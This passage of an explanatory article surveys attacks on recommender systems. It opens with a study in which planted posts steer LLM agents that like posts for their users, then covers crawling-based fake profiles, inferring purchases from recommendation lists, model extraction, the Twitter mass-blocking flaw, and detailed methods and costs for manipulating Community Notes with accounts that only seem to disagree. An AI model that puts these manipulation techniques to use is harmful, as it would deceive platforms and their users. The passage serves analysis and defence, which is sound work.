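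Xing, He and Li tested the attack on 50 user profiles, with 2,000 genuine posts and, in the standard setting, 40 planted posts at each of five stages. A language model wrote the planted posts with features that tend to appeal to such agents, such as a strong opening or a claim that something is popular. The agents ran on several models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4, for 400 rounds each. As expected from the analysis, the feed began selecting planted posts that were too far from the user's profile to qualify without the likes.

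The simulation left out other users' activity and the popularity and age of posts, all of which might push planted posts down on a real platform. The attacker also supplied about one post in eleven, which would be hard to match on a large service. A smaller share might be enough for a user with unusual interests, because planted posts mainly compete with genuine posts on the same subjects.

One possible defence is to give recent likes less weight. In the formula, halving the weight of similarity to liked posts raises the limit for *c* = 0.80 from 0.59 to 0.68, so the attacker can't lead the agent as far from its user's interests. The feed would also take longer to adapt when a user's tastes really changed.

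Identity checks would not stop this kind of attack, just as they would not stop forged views. The simulation followed one user at a time, but a collaborative recommender would also use an agent's likes to infer what similar people enjoy.

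## How much does publicly available information help an attacker?

The attacker in the *Like Trap* simulation needed only one person's public biography. Attacks that optimise fake profiles need much more information, and most experiments give the attacker a large part of the user-item matrix. On a real service, an outsider has to work from what is public: average ratings, review pages, recommendations and, on a few platforms, the source code.

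### Average ratings and rating counts

Many shops and film sites show an average rating beside each item. These averages are all an attacker needs for an average attack, and Burke and colleagues noted that the recommender itself often exposes them. A random attack needs only the overall average, which anyone can estimate from a few dozen items. Sites often show the number of ratings too, so an attacker can see which items have few ratings and will therefore be easy to push up or down.

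Keeping less data about users would not necessarily make attacks harder. In *Privacy, Shilling, and The Value of Information in Recommender Systems*, Lam and Riedl considered an operator who protects privacy by discarding ratings that add little to a person's recommendations. Every item might then have so few ratings that it becomes an easy target. But an attacker would need to know which ratings the system keeps. Lam and Riedl raised both possibilities as open questions and did not test them.

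### Crawling the review pages

On Amazon, a visitor can go from a product to its reviewers, and from each reviewer to the other products that person has publicly reviewed. A crawler, a program that follows such links automatically, can rebuild part of the user-item matrix this way. This gives the attacker real users' profiles to copy, which makes the sampling attack possible.

Aiolli, Conti and colleagues, in *On the Feasibility of Crawling-based Attacks against Recommender Systems*, measured how much an attacker gains this way. They treated a site as a network in which each user and each item has a page, and each rating links a user's page to an item's page. The crawler starts at the target's page and can open only a limited number of others. They simulated the crawl on seven data sets. The last column, calculated from their figures, gives the number of pages in 0.5% of the site, the crawl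 limit they used when testing attacks.

| Data set | Users | Items | Ratings | Share of matrix filled | Pages in a 0.5% crawl |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FilmTrust | 1,507 | 2,071 | 35,485 | 1.13% | 18 |
| BookCrossing | 1,891 | 17,631 | 92,784 | 0.28% | 98 |
| MovieLens, small | 943 | 1,639 | 99,955 | 6.47% | 13 |
| MovieLens, medium | 6,040 | 3,691 | 1.0 million | 4.49% | 49 |
| Goodreads | 18,891 | 25,475 | 1.4 million | 0.29% | 222 |
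| MovieLens, large | 138,493 | 26,164 | 20 million | 0.55% | 823 |
| Netflix | 480,188 | 17,770 | 100 million | 1.18% | 2,490 |

The crawling strategies differ in which page they open next. Two choose at random. Breadth-first crawling opens pages in the order it found them, so it explores the target's surroundings first. The backlink strategy opens the page with the most links found so far. Aiolli and colleagues added a variant, backlink++, which uses a page's true number of ratings. This number can be available without opening the page. Booking.com, for example, shows it in search results. The two backlink strategies discovered the most, almost always more than 60% of the network in the smaller data sets.

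They then checked whether the crawled data identified the right neighbours. For five random users in each data set, they listed the 10 to 200 most similar users according to the crawled data and compared this list with the one from the complete data. They did the same for items. The best crawls recovered 90% of the neighbours on a small data set and 65% on a mid-size one, but some recovered very little. On the medium MovieLens set, opening 0.1% of the pages (about ten) found less than a tenth of a user's neighbours.

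Although breadth-first crawling discovered little of the network overall, it did well in this test because people with similar tastes have rated the same items and so are only two links apart. A competitor could use this information without attacking anyone. If it recognises one of its new customers on the other site, it can base its first recommendations on that customer's neighbours there.

### Attacks built from crawled data

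Aiolli and colleagues tested the random, average and sampling attacks and two versions of the bandwagon attack on a recommender that relies on the 40 nearest neighbours. The target was a fairly popular item. The attack size was 5% of users, and each fake profile rated 5% of the items as fillers.

The attacks raised the target's predicted rating by about one point, but this was rarely enough to put the target in the top ten. The exception was FilmTrust, where attacks succeeded with every crawling strategy except random crawling. On the medium MovieLens set, attacks were more effective with complete data than with crawled data. On BookCrossing, no attack worked even with complete data. On the larger data sets, every attack based on crawled data failed.

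Aiolli and colleagues attribute the FilmTrust result to the dataset's small number of items and the way its ratings are distributed. They also describe the dataset as dense, but density can't be the main reason, because the medium MovieLens set is four times as dense.

They also tested two simple statistical checks for fake profiles. On the medium MovieLens set, these caught between 84% and 100% of the fakes in four of the attacks, but at most 10% in the sampling attack. Fakes built from crawled data were sometimes harder to detect than fakes built from complete data. On BookCrossing, the checks caught every fake built from complete data except those in the sampling attack, but at most 32% of the fakes built from crawled data. Crawling therefore seems to help an attacker hide fake profiles more than it helps them promote an item.

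Papers that assume the attacker has the full rating matrix report much stronger attacks. One reason is that a crawler can only estimate an item's average from the ratings it finds, and it can't use items it hasn't found. But missing information does not explain the failure on BookCrossing, and the study gives no full-data results for the larger datasets. The targets were also fairly popular, whereas earlier experiments were most successful at shifting predictions for rarely rated items. All the profiles followed hand-designed rules. IndirectAD, which optimises its profiles, had some success with half of the users' records, but it has not been tried on a crawl this small.

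The crawls were also short. On the medium MovieLens set, the attacker opened 49 pages, while a real attacker could open thousands. But the study assumed that one request reveals every rating on a page. A real shop may spread a popular product's reviews over hundreds of pages, and it may respond to rapid requests with CAPTCHAs or block the crawler's address. The study is good evidence that a quick crawl is a poor substitute for the full matrix, but a patient attacker might do better.

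### What recommendations reveal about people

A shop can keep purchase histories private and still reveal some purchases through its recommendations. Suppose an attacker knows from Ana's public reviews that she owns five obscure novels, and the shop publishes a list of related items for each one. If a guide to living with diabetes suddenly appears on four of the five lists, someone who owns most of these novels has probably just bought it. Ana may be the only person who owns that many of them.

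In *You Might Also Like* (2011), Calandrino, Kilzer and colleagues turned this reasoning into a set of algorithms. The attacker only watches public lists and does not need an account. The algorithms work best with obscure items, because one purchase barely changes the list shown beside a best-seller.

They tested it on several services:

- On Hunch, a site that asked users questions about themselves, the strictest setting inferred a third of the volunteers' secret answers without a mistake. There were only five volunteers.
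- On LibraryThing, a book catalogue, the attacker knew 200 books owned by each of three very active users. Over four months, the method made either 58 guesses per user with 50% accuracy or 6 with 90% accuracy, depending on the setting.
- In a simulated shop built from Netflix ratings, it identified 4.5% of active users' transactions in one month with 90% accuracy. The typical film it inferred was not among the 1,000 that an ordinary recommender would have predicted for that person, so the method was not just guessing from people's tastes.

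The results were weaker on Last.fm, a music service. The service updated its lists only once during the six-month test, so each listener's effect was mixed with that of millions of others. On Amazon, the researchers could not check most of their guesses, but they describe three customers who later reviewed the item the algorithm had inferred.

Another of their methods uses fake neighbours. Suppose a user-based recommender bases each user's recommendations on the 20 most similar users, and the attacker knows eight items in Ana's history. The attacker opens 20 accounts and gives each one those eight items. The nearest neighbours of each fake account are then the other 19 fakes and, very probably, Ana. The fakes have nothing else in their histories, so any other item the system recommends to them must come from hers. Calandrino and colleagues estimate that about eight known items are enough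 for this attack on a service with hundreds of thousands of users. The attacker can then edit the accounts' histories to target someone else.

In this attack, the attacker uses write access to read data the operator meant to keep private. The study was about privacy and did not involve promoting anything, but an attacker could use the stolen histories to build fake profiles that closely match a chosen person or group.

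### Copying a recommender by questioning it

Attackers can use recommendations to build a surrogate model without any real users' records. In model extraction, they submit invented histories to the recommender, save the lists it returns, and train the surrogate to produce the same lists.

*Black-Box Attacks on Sequential Recommenders via Data-Free Model Extraction* applies model extraction to recommenders that predict a person's next choice from the order of earlier ones. The attacker's program starts with a random item and requests a list of 100 recommendations. It picks one, adds it to the history and requests a new list. Because the recommender learned from real sequences of choices, the invented histories come to resemble real ones.

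The lists give only an order, without scores, so training has to make the copy reproduce that order. It reduces the loss

average of max(0, *s*ᵢ₊₁ − *s*ᵢ + λ₁) + average of max(0, *n*ᵢ − *s*ᵢ + λ₂)

Here *s*ᵢ is the copy's score for the item the victim ranked in place *i*, *n*ᵢ is its score for a randomly chosen item, and λ₁ and λ₂ are the required gaps. Suppose λ₁ is 0.5 and the copy scores the victim's first two choices 1.2 and 1.0. This pair adds 1.0 − 1.2 + 0.5 = 0.3 to the loss, and adds nothing once the gap between the scores reaches 0.5. The second part of the formula keeps randomly chosen items below the recommended ones.

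With 5,000 invented histories, the copy and the victim shared an average of 5.7 of their top ten items, compared with 4.5 when the histories were random. The overlap ranged from 7.5 items for one model on MovieLens to 2.9 for another on Amazon beauty products, where most items have very few ratings. Each history grew to 50 or 200 items, with a new list after every step, so an attacker would have to collect between 250,000 and a million lists. On a live service, the attacker would also need accounts to act out these histories.

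The researchers then used the copies to design fake profiles. They attacked SASRec, a neural network that reads a user's history in order, on two datasets, with about 1% fake users in each. On the beauty data, 402 fake users raised the ranking score of moderately popular targets from 0.030 to 0.309, where 1 means the target always comes first. On MovieLens, 60 fake users raised it only from 0.034 to 0.067, although the copy resembled the victim much more closely there, so a faithful copy does not guarantee an effective attack. The test ranked each target against only 100 random items, which is much easier than competing with a whole catalogue.

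In *LLM4MEA*, Zhao, Jing and colleagues (2025) had a language model choose the items so that each invented customer would have consistent tastes. For the Amazon beauty data, the language model cost about $8 to $38, depending on how many items it picked at a time. The table gives the share of top-ten recommendations that the copy had in common with the victim, a model called NARM.

| How the attacker creates histories | Beauty products | Games |
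|---|---|---|
| Completely at random | 63% | 58% |
| Random choices from the victim's lists | 32% | 61% |
| Language model's choices from the lists | 40% | 62% |
| Language model's choices plus random histories | 64% | 67% |

On the beauty data, the language model added little, and most of the improvement came from the random histories, which include items the victim rarely recommends. On the game data, combining the two worked better than using either alone.

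An attacker can also combine extraction with crawling. *Few-shot Model Extraction Attacks against Sequential Recommender Systems* (2024) examines attackers who have a small amount of real user data, which a crawl could supply. This data had mixed effects in tests by Zhao and colleagues. On beauty products, it raised agreement for the older method from 32% to 47% but lowered it for their own method from 64% to 59%.

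Operators can make extraction harder by showing shorter lists. Zhao and colleagues also replaced a tenth of each list with random items, which reduced agreement on the beauty data from 64% to 45%. They say this hardly affects the quality of recommendations, but they give no figures. A customer who sees ten suggestions would get one random item on average. Copies were less accurate when the attacker used a different type of model from the victim's, so keeping the design secret gives some protection.

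### The Twitter code and CVE-2023-29218

Twitter gave up part of that protection on 31 March 2023, when it published portions of the code that selects posts for users' timelines (Fortune, 2023). In CSMaP's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, a researcher described the release as heavily redacted and incomplete, but it did include a ranking formula. According to an analysis from the Knight First Amendment Institute, the formula gave a high weight to the predicted chance of negative feedback, and people could use such information to game the system.

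CVE, a catalogue that numbers publicly reported software flaws, listed a weakness in the code three days after the release. MITRE's *CVE-2023-29218* (2023) describes how a group of accounts could lower another account's reputation score by coordinating to unfollow, mute, block and report it. NIST, the US standards agency, rated the attack easy to carry out and its effect on availability high.

Twitter disagreed that this was a flaw. In June 2023, MITRE marked the entry as disputed and added the company's reply that the effect of negative signals on ranking was "a conscious design decision". Users need some way to indicate what they don't want to see, but a thousand people conspiring to block a critic send the same signals as if they were blocking a spammer.

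It is also unclear how much damage anyone did. MITRE's entry states that people exploited the weakness in March and April 2023, but it cites only online posts and a report on the code-sharing site GitHub, and gives no measurements. In 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added an assessment to the entry that listed exploitation as "none".

Twitter's system already had the weakness before its code was published. The dates suggest that some of the reported attacks also came before publication, since the code became public only on the last day of March. Attackers could guess without the code that mass blocking might hurt an account, but the code could confirm the guess and show which signals counted, which might have encouraged more people to try. There are no before-and-after figures to show whether it did. Publication also let outsiders identify the problem and led the company to state that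 the effect was intentional.

### What X has published since

X (formerly Twitter) released the code for a new version of its main feed on 20 January 2026. Elon Musk, its owner, had promised an update every four weeks (PPC Land, 2026). The system's structure was public, but how it evaluated content remained unclear, according to heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*. Researchers told Engadget (2026) that the release did not offer useful transparency. A major update followed on 15 May, according to a walkthrough by nisalrenuja (2026), and another release came in mid-August, which users discussed on Slashdot (2026).

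The current code includes the actual weights. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted reading of it, explains that the system predicts the probability of about sixty reactions to each post, multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results. The weight is 0.5 for a like and −234 for a report. These weights apply to predictions for one viewer, not to counts of past reactions, so some people were wrong to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. If a viewer has a predicted 10% chance of liking a post and a 0.01% chance of reporting it, the like adds 0.05 to the score and the report subtracts about 0.023.

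This formula therefore doesn't deduct a fixed amount for each report, which a simple version of the 2023 attack would need it to do. Coordinated reports could still matter if they raise the model's estimate of how likely other viewers are to report the same account, or if they affect moderation systems outside the formula, so the published formula isn't enough to determine whether mass reporting still works.

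The code does give attackers some practical guidance. When several posts by one author compete for places in a feed, the first keeps its full score, the second 62.5%, the third 43.75% and the fourth 34%. Four equally strong posts from one account therefore score only as much in total as about 2.4 such posts from separate accounts. Another rule can lift a post to around 15th place if its author has fewer than 1,000 followers and the post has fewer than 1,000 views. Both rules favour someone who runs several small accounts, but that person still has to write posts that the model predicts people will like.

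## What happens when a platform publishes both its code and its ratings?

The code for X's main feed is public, but calculating a particular post's score also requires private records of what each viewer has done. For Community Notes, X publishes the scoring code along with all notes, ratings and contributor data, and releases the ratings after 48 hours. According to *Open-source code*, a page of X's documentation, anyone who runs the code on the data for a given date gets the same scores and statuses that the live system had then.

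The programme began in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. A note might explain that a photograph of a flood is ten years old. Contributors rate each note Helpful, Somewhat Helpful or Not Helpful. At first, a note needed 84% Helpful ratings. Outside researchers pointed out that a coordinated group could abuse this rule, because enough accounts can produce any percentage.

*Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) described the replacement, a bridging algorithm. Bridging algorithms reward items approved by people who usually disagree, so a thousand votes from one political camp should count for less than a few dozen from opposing camps.

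### Separating quality from viewpoint

In this version of matrix factorization, each vector is a single number. The algorithm predicts user *u*'s rating of note *n* as

r̂ᵤₙ = μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

where Helpful counts as 1, Somewhat Helpful as 0.5 and Not Helpful as 0. The terms are:

- μ, the global mean, which reflects how readily contributors in general rate notes as helpful
- *i*ᵤ, the rater intercept, which is higher for generous raters
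- *i*ₙ, the note intercept, which is the note's score
- *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ, the rater factor times the note factor, which is positive when the rater's viewpoint matches the note's and negative when they clash

Nobody tells the software what the factors mean. In practice they usually follow political orientation, but which side gets the positive numbers is arbitrary.

An ordinary recommender would use the whole sum to decide what to show each person. Community Notes keeps only the note intercept, which is the same for everyone. X shows a note publicly if its intercept reaches 0.40, its factor lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and it passes several other checks. X locks the note's status when the note is two weeks old.

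For a single note, the calculation amounts to fitting a straight line to its ratings on a graph. Each rating is a point whose horizontal position is the rater's factor and whose height is the rating minus both μ and the rater's intercept. The line's slope is the note factor, and its height at zero is the note intercept. The score therefore estimates what a politically neutral rater would think of the note.

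Training penalizes large intercepts five times as heavily as large factors. So when either viewpoint or quality could explain a set of ratings, the software attributes the ratings more to viewpoint. Laprevotte (2026) calculates in *Needs More Ratings* that the penalty on a note's intercept has the same effect as adding about nine ratings that give the note no credit for quality.

The table applies these penalties to invented notes. Each rater sits at either +0.5 or −0.5, and μ and the rater intercepts are all 0.17, a typical value in X's data. A Helpful rating then has a height of 0.66, and a Not Helpful rating has a height of −0.34. The raters' positions and intercepts stay fixed.

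| Ratings | Share Helpful | Note factor | Note intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Helpful from each side | 100% | 0 | 0.46 |
| 20 Helpful from the positive side | 100% | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| 1,000 Helpful from the positive side | 100% | 0.73 | 0.29 |
| 18 Helpful from the positive side, 2 Not Helpful from the negative side | 90% | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| 10 Helpful from the positive side, 10 Not Helpful from the negative side | 50% | 0.74 | 0.11 |

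Only the first note passes, though the old rule would have accepted the first four. Even a thousand supporters from one side leave the score at 0.29, because a large note factor can account for their approval.

This protection depends partly on those supporters having the same viewpoint. If the thousand raters were spread evenly between +0.3 and +0.7 and all chose Helpful, viewpoint would explain less of their approval, and the note's intercept would be about 0.57. X covers this case with a separate rule that requires at least four Helpful ratings from each side.

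The penalties also make the score depend on the number of ratings. In the example, a note that everyone on both sides likes needs 14 ratings to reach 0.40. Laprevotte points out that a Helpful rating can even lower the score. Suppose a note has 20 ratings and a score of 0.402, and the model predicts a rating of 0.70 from the next rater, based on that person's generosity and viewpoint. A Helpful rating exceeds this prediction by only 0.30, which is less than the note's current score, so the score falls to 0.399 and the note fails.

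### Accounts that only seem to disagree

A rater's factor depends entirely on that person's past ratings, so someone with several accounts can make each one appear to hold a different viewpoint. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) works out how to do this and how much effect it would have. The paper discloses that four of its seven authors work on Community Notes at xAI, the company behind X, and that the lead author was an intern on the team.

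The attack has two phases. In the first, each account rates existing notes as a person with the chosen viewpoint would. The attacker puts the desired factor into the formula, calculates the expected rating and picks the nearest option. For a note with an intercept of 0.2 and a factor of 0.8, the formula gives

- 0.17 + 0.17 + 0.2 + (0.4 × 0.8) = 0.86 for an account that should end up at +0.4, so it chooses Helpful
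- 0.17 + 0.17 + 0.2 − (0.4 × 0.8) = 0.22 for an account that should end up at −0.4, so it chooses Not Helpful

In the second phase, all the accounts usually rate the target note Helpful, and the algorithm treats this as agreement between opponents.

The attacker needs the intercept and factor of notes that are too new to appear in the public data, so Selvam and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict both from a note's text. They trained it on about 427,000 older notes whose values they had calculated with X's code. The predictions were only moderately accurate, but good enough for the attack. In a simulation, 100 accounts each rated 100 randomly chosen notes, aiming for positions spread evenly from −0.5 to +0.5. The accounts ended up between about −0.4 and +0.4.

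The note in the table with 20 Helpful ratings from the positive side shows why these positions are valuable. Four more Helpful ratings from the same side raise its score only from 0.24 to 0.25, while four from accounts at −0.4 raise it to 0.41 and meet the requirement for support from each side.

Selvam and colleagues then estimated how many extra ratings it would take to raise the scores of real notes above 0.40. They used a data set from January 2025, with 126.9 million ratings of 1.85 million notes, and tested the notes less than two weeks old. At each step, their program added the rating that would raise the score most and recalculated. The table gives the share of notes that needed fewer than ten extra ratings.

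| Notes with a starting score below | Attacker's accounts between −0.4 and +0.4 | Attacker's accounts between −1 and +1 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05, the cut-off for Not Helpful status | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.13, the lowest quarter | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.24, the lower half | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| 0.40, the cut-off for Helpful status | 27.2% | 31.6% |

According to the paper's headline figure, an attacker could push up to 10.7% of notes with below-median scores over the threshold. This assumes the attacker's accounts can be anywhere in the range that real users occupy. The figure drops to 7.0% for the narrower range that the simulated accounts reached. The difference may not matter much in practice, since the simulated accounts never aimed beyond 0.5.

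A low score also doesn't mean that a note is false. Laprevotte examined about 530,000 notes that passed every other main check but had scores below 0.40. A third of them would have qualified if they had received more ratings like the ones they already had. Pushing one of these notes over that threshold might only publish something that honest raters would have approved anyway. None of the notes that raters had clearly rejected, with scores below −0.05, could be pushed over it with fewer than ten ratings.

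The same method works in reverse to remove a published note. X makes this slightly harder by letting some notes keep their status until their scores fall below 0.39. But an attacker may be able to make it easier by adding tags, such as a complaint about unreliable sources, because X raises the required score to 0.50 if enough raters choose them.

### How a "Not Helpful" rating can raise the score

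In rare cases, rating a note Not Helpful is the best way to promote it. For example, the line for the earlier note with 20 Helpful ratings at +0.5 passes near a cluster of points at a height of 0.66, slopes upwards to the right and crosses zero at 0.24.

Suppose a rater at +1, further out on the same side, now chooses Not Helpful. The new point is low and far to the right, so it pulls down the right end of the line. The 20 earlier points hold the line in place at +0.5, so the left end rises and the height at zero goes from 0.24 to 0.28. A Helpful rating from the same person would have raised it only to 0.25.

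In the model, the objection from a more extreme rater suggests that the note suits that side less than it seemed to. The software then attributes the 20 approvals less to viewpoint and more to quality.

This works only if the existing raters' positions are close together on one side. If their average is 0.5 and a new rater is at 1, a Not Helpful rating works better than a Helpful one when the standard deviation of the existing positions is below about 0.5. The attacker can check this because X publishes the ratings, and anyone can calculate the positions from them.

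### The price of one note

Selvam and colleagues estimate the cost of manipulating one note as

*C* = *c*ₘ + (*n*ᵥ × *n*ₐ × *c*ₐ) + (*n*ᵥ × *c*ᵥ)

| Symbol | Meaning | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| *c*ₘ | Training the model that predicts note scores | About $0 |
| *n*ᵥ | Ratings needed on the target note | 10 |
| *n*ₐ | Accounts needed for each rating that counts | 1 |
| *c*ₐ | Keeping one account for a month | $3 |
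| *c*ᵥ | Casting one rating | $0.05 |

Processing the text of every note would cost less than $20 at commercial prices, and one provider's free allowance covers it. The $3 is for a cheap prepaid phone plan, since each contributor must verify a phone number. The five cents is for ten seconds of work at California's minimum wage. The total is

$0 + (10 × 1 × $3) + (10 × $0.05) = $30 + $0.50 = $30.50

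This estimate is probably too low for a first attack. It leaves out the ratings that give the accounts their apparent viewpoints, which would add $50 at 100 ratings per account, as in the simulation. Accounts must also be six months old, and paying for ten phone numbers for that long would cost $180 instead of $30. However, an attacker could reuse the accounts and spread these costs over many notes, until X noticed the pattern.

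Phone numbers are by far the largest cost in the formula, so the most effective defence is to force the attacker to use more accounts. X could do this by letting only a random sample of contributors influence each note. If the sample were 1%, an attacker with ten accounts would usually have none in it. To get ten counted votes on average, the attacker would need 1,000 accounts, which would raise *n*ₐ from 1 to 100 and the cost of the accounts from $30 to $3,000.

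Other defences would harm honest users more. A higher threshold would delay good notes as well as bad ones, and stricter identity checks would exclude some genuine contributors. Giving each rater more than one factor might make the attack harder, but the software could then reward agreement between people who differ in their taste for jokes rather than in their politics.

### What X added, and what the test left out

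The version X introduced, called population sample filtering, still lets everyone rate any note. Contributors find some notes on their own, and X asks them to rate others through notifications and a tab. X's *Needs Your Help ranking* describes the tab, which shows each contributor ten posts with notes that need more ratings. The filter recalculates a note's score using only the ratings X solicited. If this score differs too much from the score based on all ratings, X does not give the note Helpful status.

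An attacker can send ten accounts to a chosen note but cannot choose which notes X asks those accounts to rate. But Selvam and colleagues don't report how often the filter would have stopped their attack, and the 1% in the cost estimate is illustrative, not X's actual rate. As they describe it, the filter can only block notes, so it would not restore a good note that coordinated accounts had voted down.

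The test also left out several safeguards that X already had:

- **Correlated rater detection** looks for accounts that rate the same notes in suspiciously similar ways. X can discard their ratings or recalculate the scores without them.
- **The rater engagement check** recalculates each score without the most active 0.1% of raters, and holds back notes that then score too low.
- **Minimum support from each side** requires at least four Helpful ratings from raters with positive factors and four from raters with negative ones.
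- **Stabilisation periods** delay publication so that more people can rate a note that has provisionally passed.

Requiring support from both sides barely hinders this attack, because the accounts already appear to come from both. The first two safeguards hinder an attacker who reuses accounts more than one who attacks a single note. X also strengthened its detection after the date of the test data. BetaNews' *X uses ‘robustness update’ to improve its flawed Community Notes system* (2025) reported that X had begun looking for coordination between note writers and raters.

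Honest raters also offer some protection, because a published note attracts more attention and ratings, which can push a poor note back below the threshold. The estimate of fewer than ten ratings therefore covers only the central formula and assumes that nobody else reacts. Selvam and colleagues did not manipulate any live notes, so the estimate is not a measured success rate against X.

### A simulated crowd with dishonest members

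If enough real contributors want to suppress good notes, they can do it without fake accounts. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) simulated 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.84 million ratings, then ran X's algorithm on them. Because they set each note's true quality and bias themselves, they could count the algorithm's mistakes, which isn't possible with real data.

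The study focused on two kinds of mistake. The suppression rate is the share of helpful notes that the algorithm fails to publish, and the pollution rate is the share of published notes that are unhelpful. In a small test where 2,000 honest people each rated all 2,000 notes, suppression was 1.3% and pollution was 7%. With realistic gaps in the ratings, suppression was around 40% or higher in most tests, even when everyone was honest.

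Truong and colleagues then had some raters deliberately mis-rate helpful notes while rating unhelpful notes honestly. These raters did not coordinate. When about 12% of raters did this every time, both rates reached 100%, which means that the algorithm published only unhelpful notes.

In another test, the bad raters attacked only helpful notes that leaned one way. They had to make up about 20% of all raters to suppress all of these notes, and notes that leaned the other way were almost unaffected. The share of targeted notes that the algorithm published fell from about 20% to 1%. A much smaller group of bad raters could be enough when honest raters were polarised or favoured notes from their own side. Depending on the conditions, bad raters had to make up between 5% and 19% of all raters to suppress 90% of the targeted notes.

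The researchers attribute the collapse to the algorithm's helpfulness filter, which removes people whose ratings match the final outcome less than two thirds of the time. Once there are enough bad raters, they change the outcomes to match their own ratings, so the filter no longer removes them. But the results barely changed when the researchers turned the filter off, so its failure is unlikely to be the main cause. The simpler explanation is that the bad ratings lower the scores directly.

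The simulation rests on several assumptions:

- One number captures each person's and each note's bias, as in X's model. Truong and colleagues argue that this makes the test easy, because real disagreements have more dimensions.
- In the test that produced the 12% figure, neither raters nor notes were polarised.
- A note's true helpfulness is a number in the model, which isn't the same as factual accuracy.
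- Bad raters can tell which notes deserve publication, and for those they swap the probabilities of choosing Helpful and Not Helpful.
- A note counts as published if it passes the basic limits on its intercept and factor, whatever X's other checks would do.

The fourth assumption makes the bad raters unusually effective, since real partisans would misjudge some notes. Truong and colleagues found similar error rates in simulations with up to 100,000 notes, so the 12% figure may hold on larger systems. But X has about 1.5 million raters, according to Laprevotte, and few groups could recruit 12% of them, or 180,000 people.

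The two studies suggest that a few well-placed accounts might change the status of one note, but ruining the whole system would take a large movement. Coordinated groups of real users can fall between these extremes. Columbia Journalism Review reports that a Telegram channel with more than 160,000 subscribers asked its followers to rate a particular note Not Helpful, and the note lost its Helpful status about a day later.

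### Should X keep publishing?

The case for secrecy depends on two assumptions, that the published material gives attackers something they could not easily get otherwise and that X's staff would find most faults without outside help. The study by Selvam and colleagues supports the first. The public files give an attacker everything needed to calculate each account's apparent viewpoint, find notes just below the threshold and rehearse the attack on a private copy, where X cannot detect failed attempts. Selvam and colleagues accept that X cannot make this preparation much harder without giving up some transparency.

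The ratings probably help an attacker more than the code does. X's staff described the basic formula in a 2022 paper, and a competent programmer could rebuild it from that. Without the ratings, the attacker would have little to train a prediction model on and could only guess where each account stood. The attacker could still use trial and error, since everyone can see which notes X publishes, but this would be slower and would expose the accounts.

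The case for openness assumes that attackers would eventually learn the rules anyway, that outsiders will find faults before attackers exploit them, and that X will act on the findings. X says it publishes the algorithm and data so that anyone can audit and analyse them. Outsiders have identified the weakness of the 84% rule, Truong and colleagues ran their tests on the public code, and others have used the data to design fixes.

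Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, propose giving more weight to raters whose past ratings tracked note quality after accounting for viewpoint. They replace *i*ₙ in the formula with ρᵤ × *i*ₙ, where ρᵤ is the rater's sensitivity to quality. They tested this on 45 million real ratings, adding attacks in which groups of 10 to 80 existing raters voted down good notes from the other side. On a measure based on squared changes, the attacks moved the notes' scores 8% to 39% less than under the standard model.

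The change might do little against accounts prepared as Selvam and colleagues describe. Those accounts rate each note according to its predicted quality, so they would probably earn good reputations before attacking. Goyal and colleagues warn that someone could build a reputation honestly and then use it against a few targets. They also note that both the current algorithm and theirs treat newcomers as politically neutral until they have rated enough notes, which makes new accounts useful to an attacker.

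Laprevotte proposes publishing a note when it has stronger support and weaker opposition than several notes X has already published. Under this rule, an extra supporting rating could never count against a note, as long as the comparison notes and the estimates of raters' habits stayed the same. In a replay of 857,256 past notes, which required the full rating history, the rule would have published 35,945 that X did not.

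Outsiders can find faults more easily than they can repair them. X develops the code internally and copies it to the public site when it releases an update. In a 2024 version of its instructions, X invites analyses and alternative scoring ideas, but not changes to the core algorithm. Population sample filtering, the only repair discussed here that X is known to have adopted, came from a project that included X staff. Its adoption is good evidence that open data can support useful collaboration, but weaker evidence that X acts on criticism from outsiders.

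Delaying the release of ratings for longer might be a reasonable compromise. X locks a note's status after two weeks, so if it withheld the ratings until then, attackers could no longer use the files to find live notes close to the threshold. They could still train a prediction model on older data and estimate their accounts' standing. Researchers could still check past decisions, but they would notice a campaign in the data only after it was over.

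Secrecy has not solved the problem at Meta, which adopted X's published algorithm for Facebook, Instagram and Threads but, according to Truong and colleagues, gives researchers no access to its own data or algorithm. Laprevotte reports that Meta has concluded its system is too slow and too vulnerable to manipulation to expand the pilot to more countries. Meta's secrecy gives attackers less to work with than they have on X, but it also prevents outsiders from measuring the weakness or testing a repair. The weakness in Community Notes would remain if X stopped publishing because it comes from the design, as does the mass-blocking flaw listed as CVE-2023-29218. X would immediately lose outside checks, and attackers would still have every file they had already downloaded.

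## How well can operators detect fake profiles?

Regardless of what it publishes, an operator can look for fake accounts and act on them before they affect anyone's recommendations. X, for example, checks for accounts that rate suspiciously alike. A detector can miss fake accounts or flag real users. Recall is the share of fake accounts it finds, and the false-alarm rate is the share of real users it flags. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are fake, which depends on how common fakes are as well as on the detector.

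### What gives a fake profile away

The simplest detectors calculate a few numbers for each account. A common one that Sundar and colleagues describe is rating deviation from mean agreement, or RDMA:

RDMA(*u*) = (1 / *n*ᵤ) × Σᵢ |*r*ᵤᵢ − *r̄*ᵢ| / *m*ᵢ

Here *n*ᵤ is the number of items the user has rated, *r̄*ᵢ is item *i*'s average rating and *m*ᵢ is the number of ratings it has. A rating that differs from the average counts for more when the item has few ratings, because fake profiles have the most influence on those items.

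MeanVar is designed to detect average attacks. It is the average squared difference between an account's ratings and each item's average rating, excluding the suspected target. Most people disagree with the average fairly often, so a very low value is suspicious.

The author who opened two accounts to promote a new novel to Ana used each to rate four well-known novels 4, 4, 2 and 3, close to their displayed averages of 3.8, 3.6, 2.0 and 2.6, and to give the new novel a 5. In this example, each well-known novel has 1,000 ratings. The new one has five ratings, with an average of 3.4: a 2 from Faye, a 1 from Gus, a 4 from Ivan and the two fake 5s.

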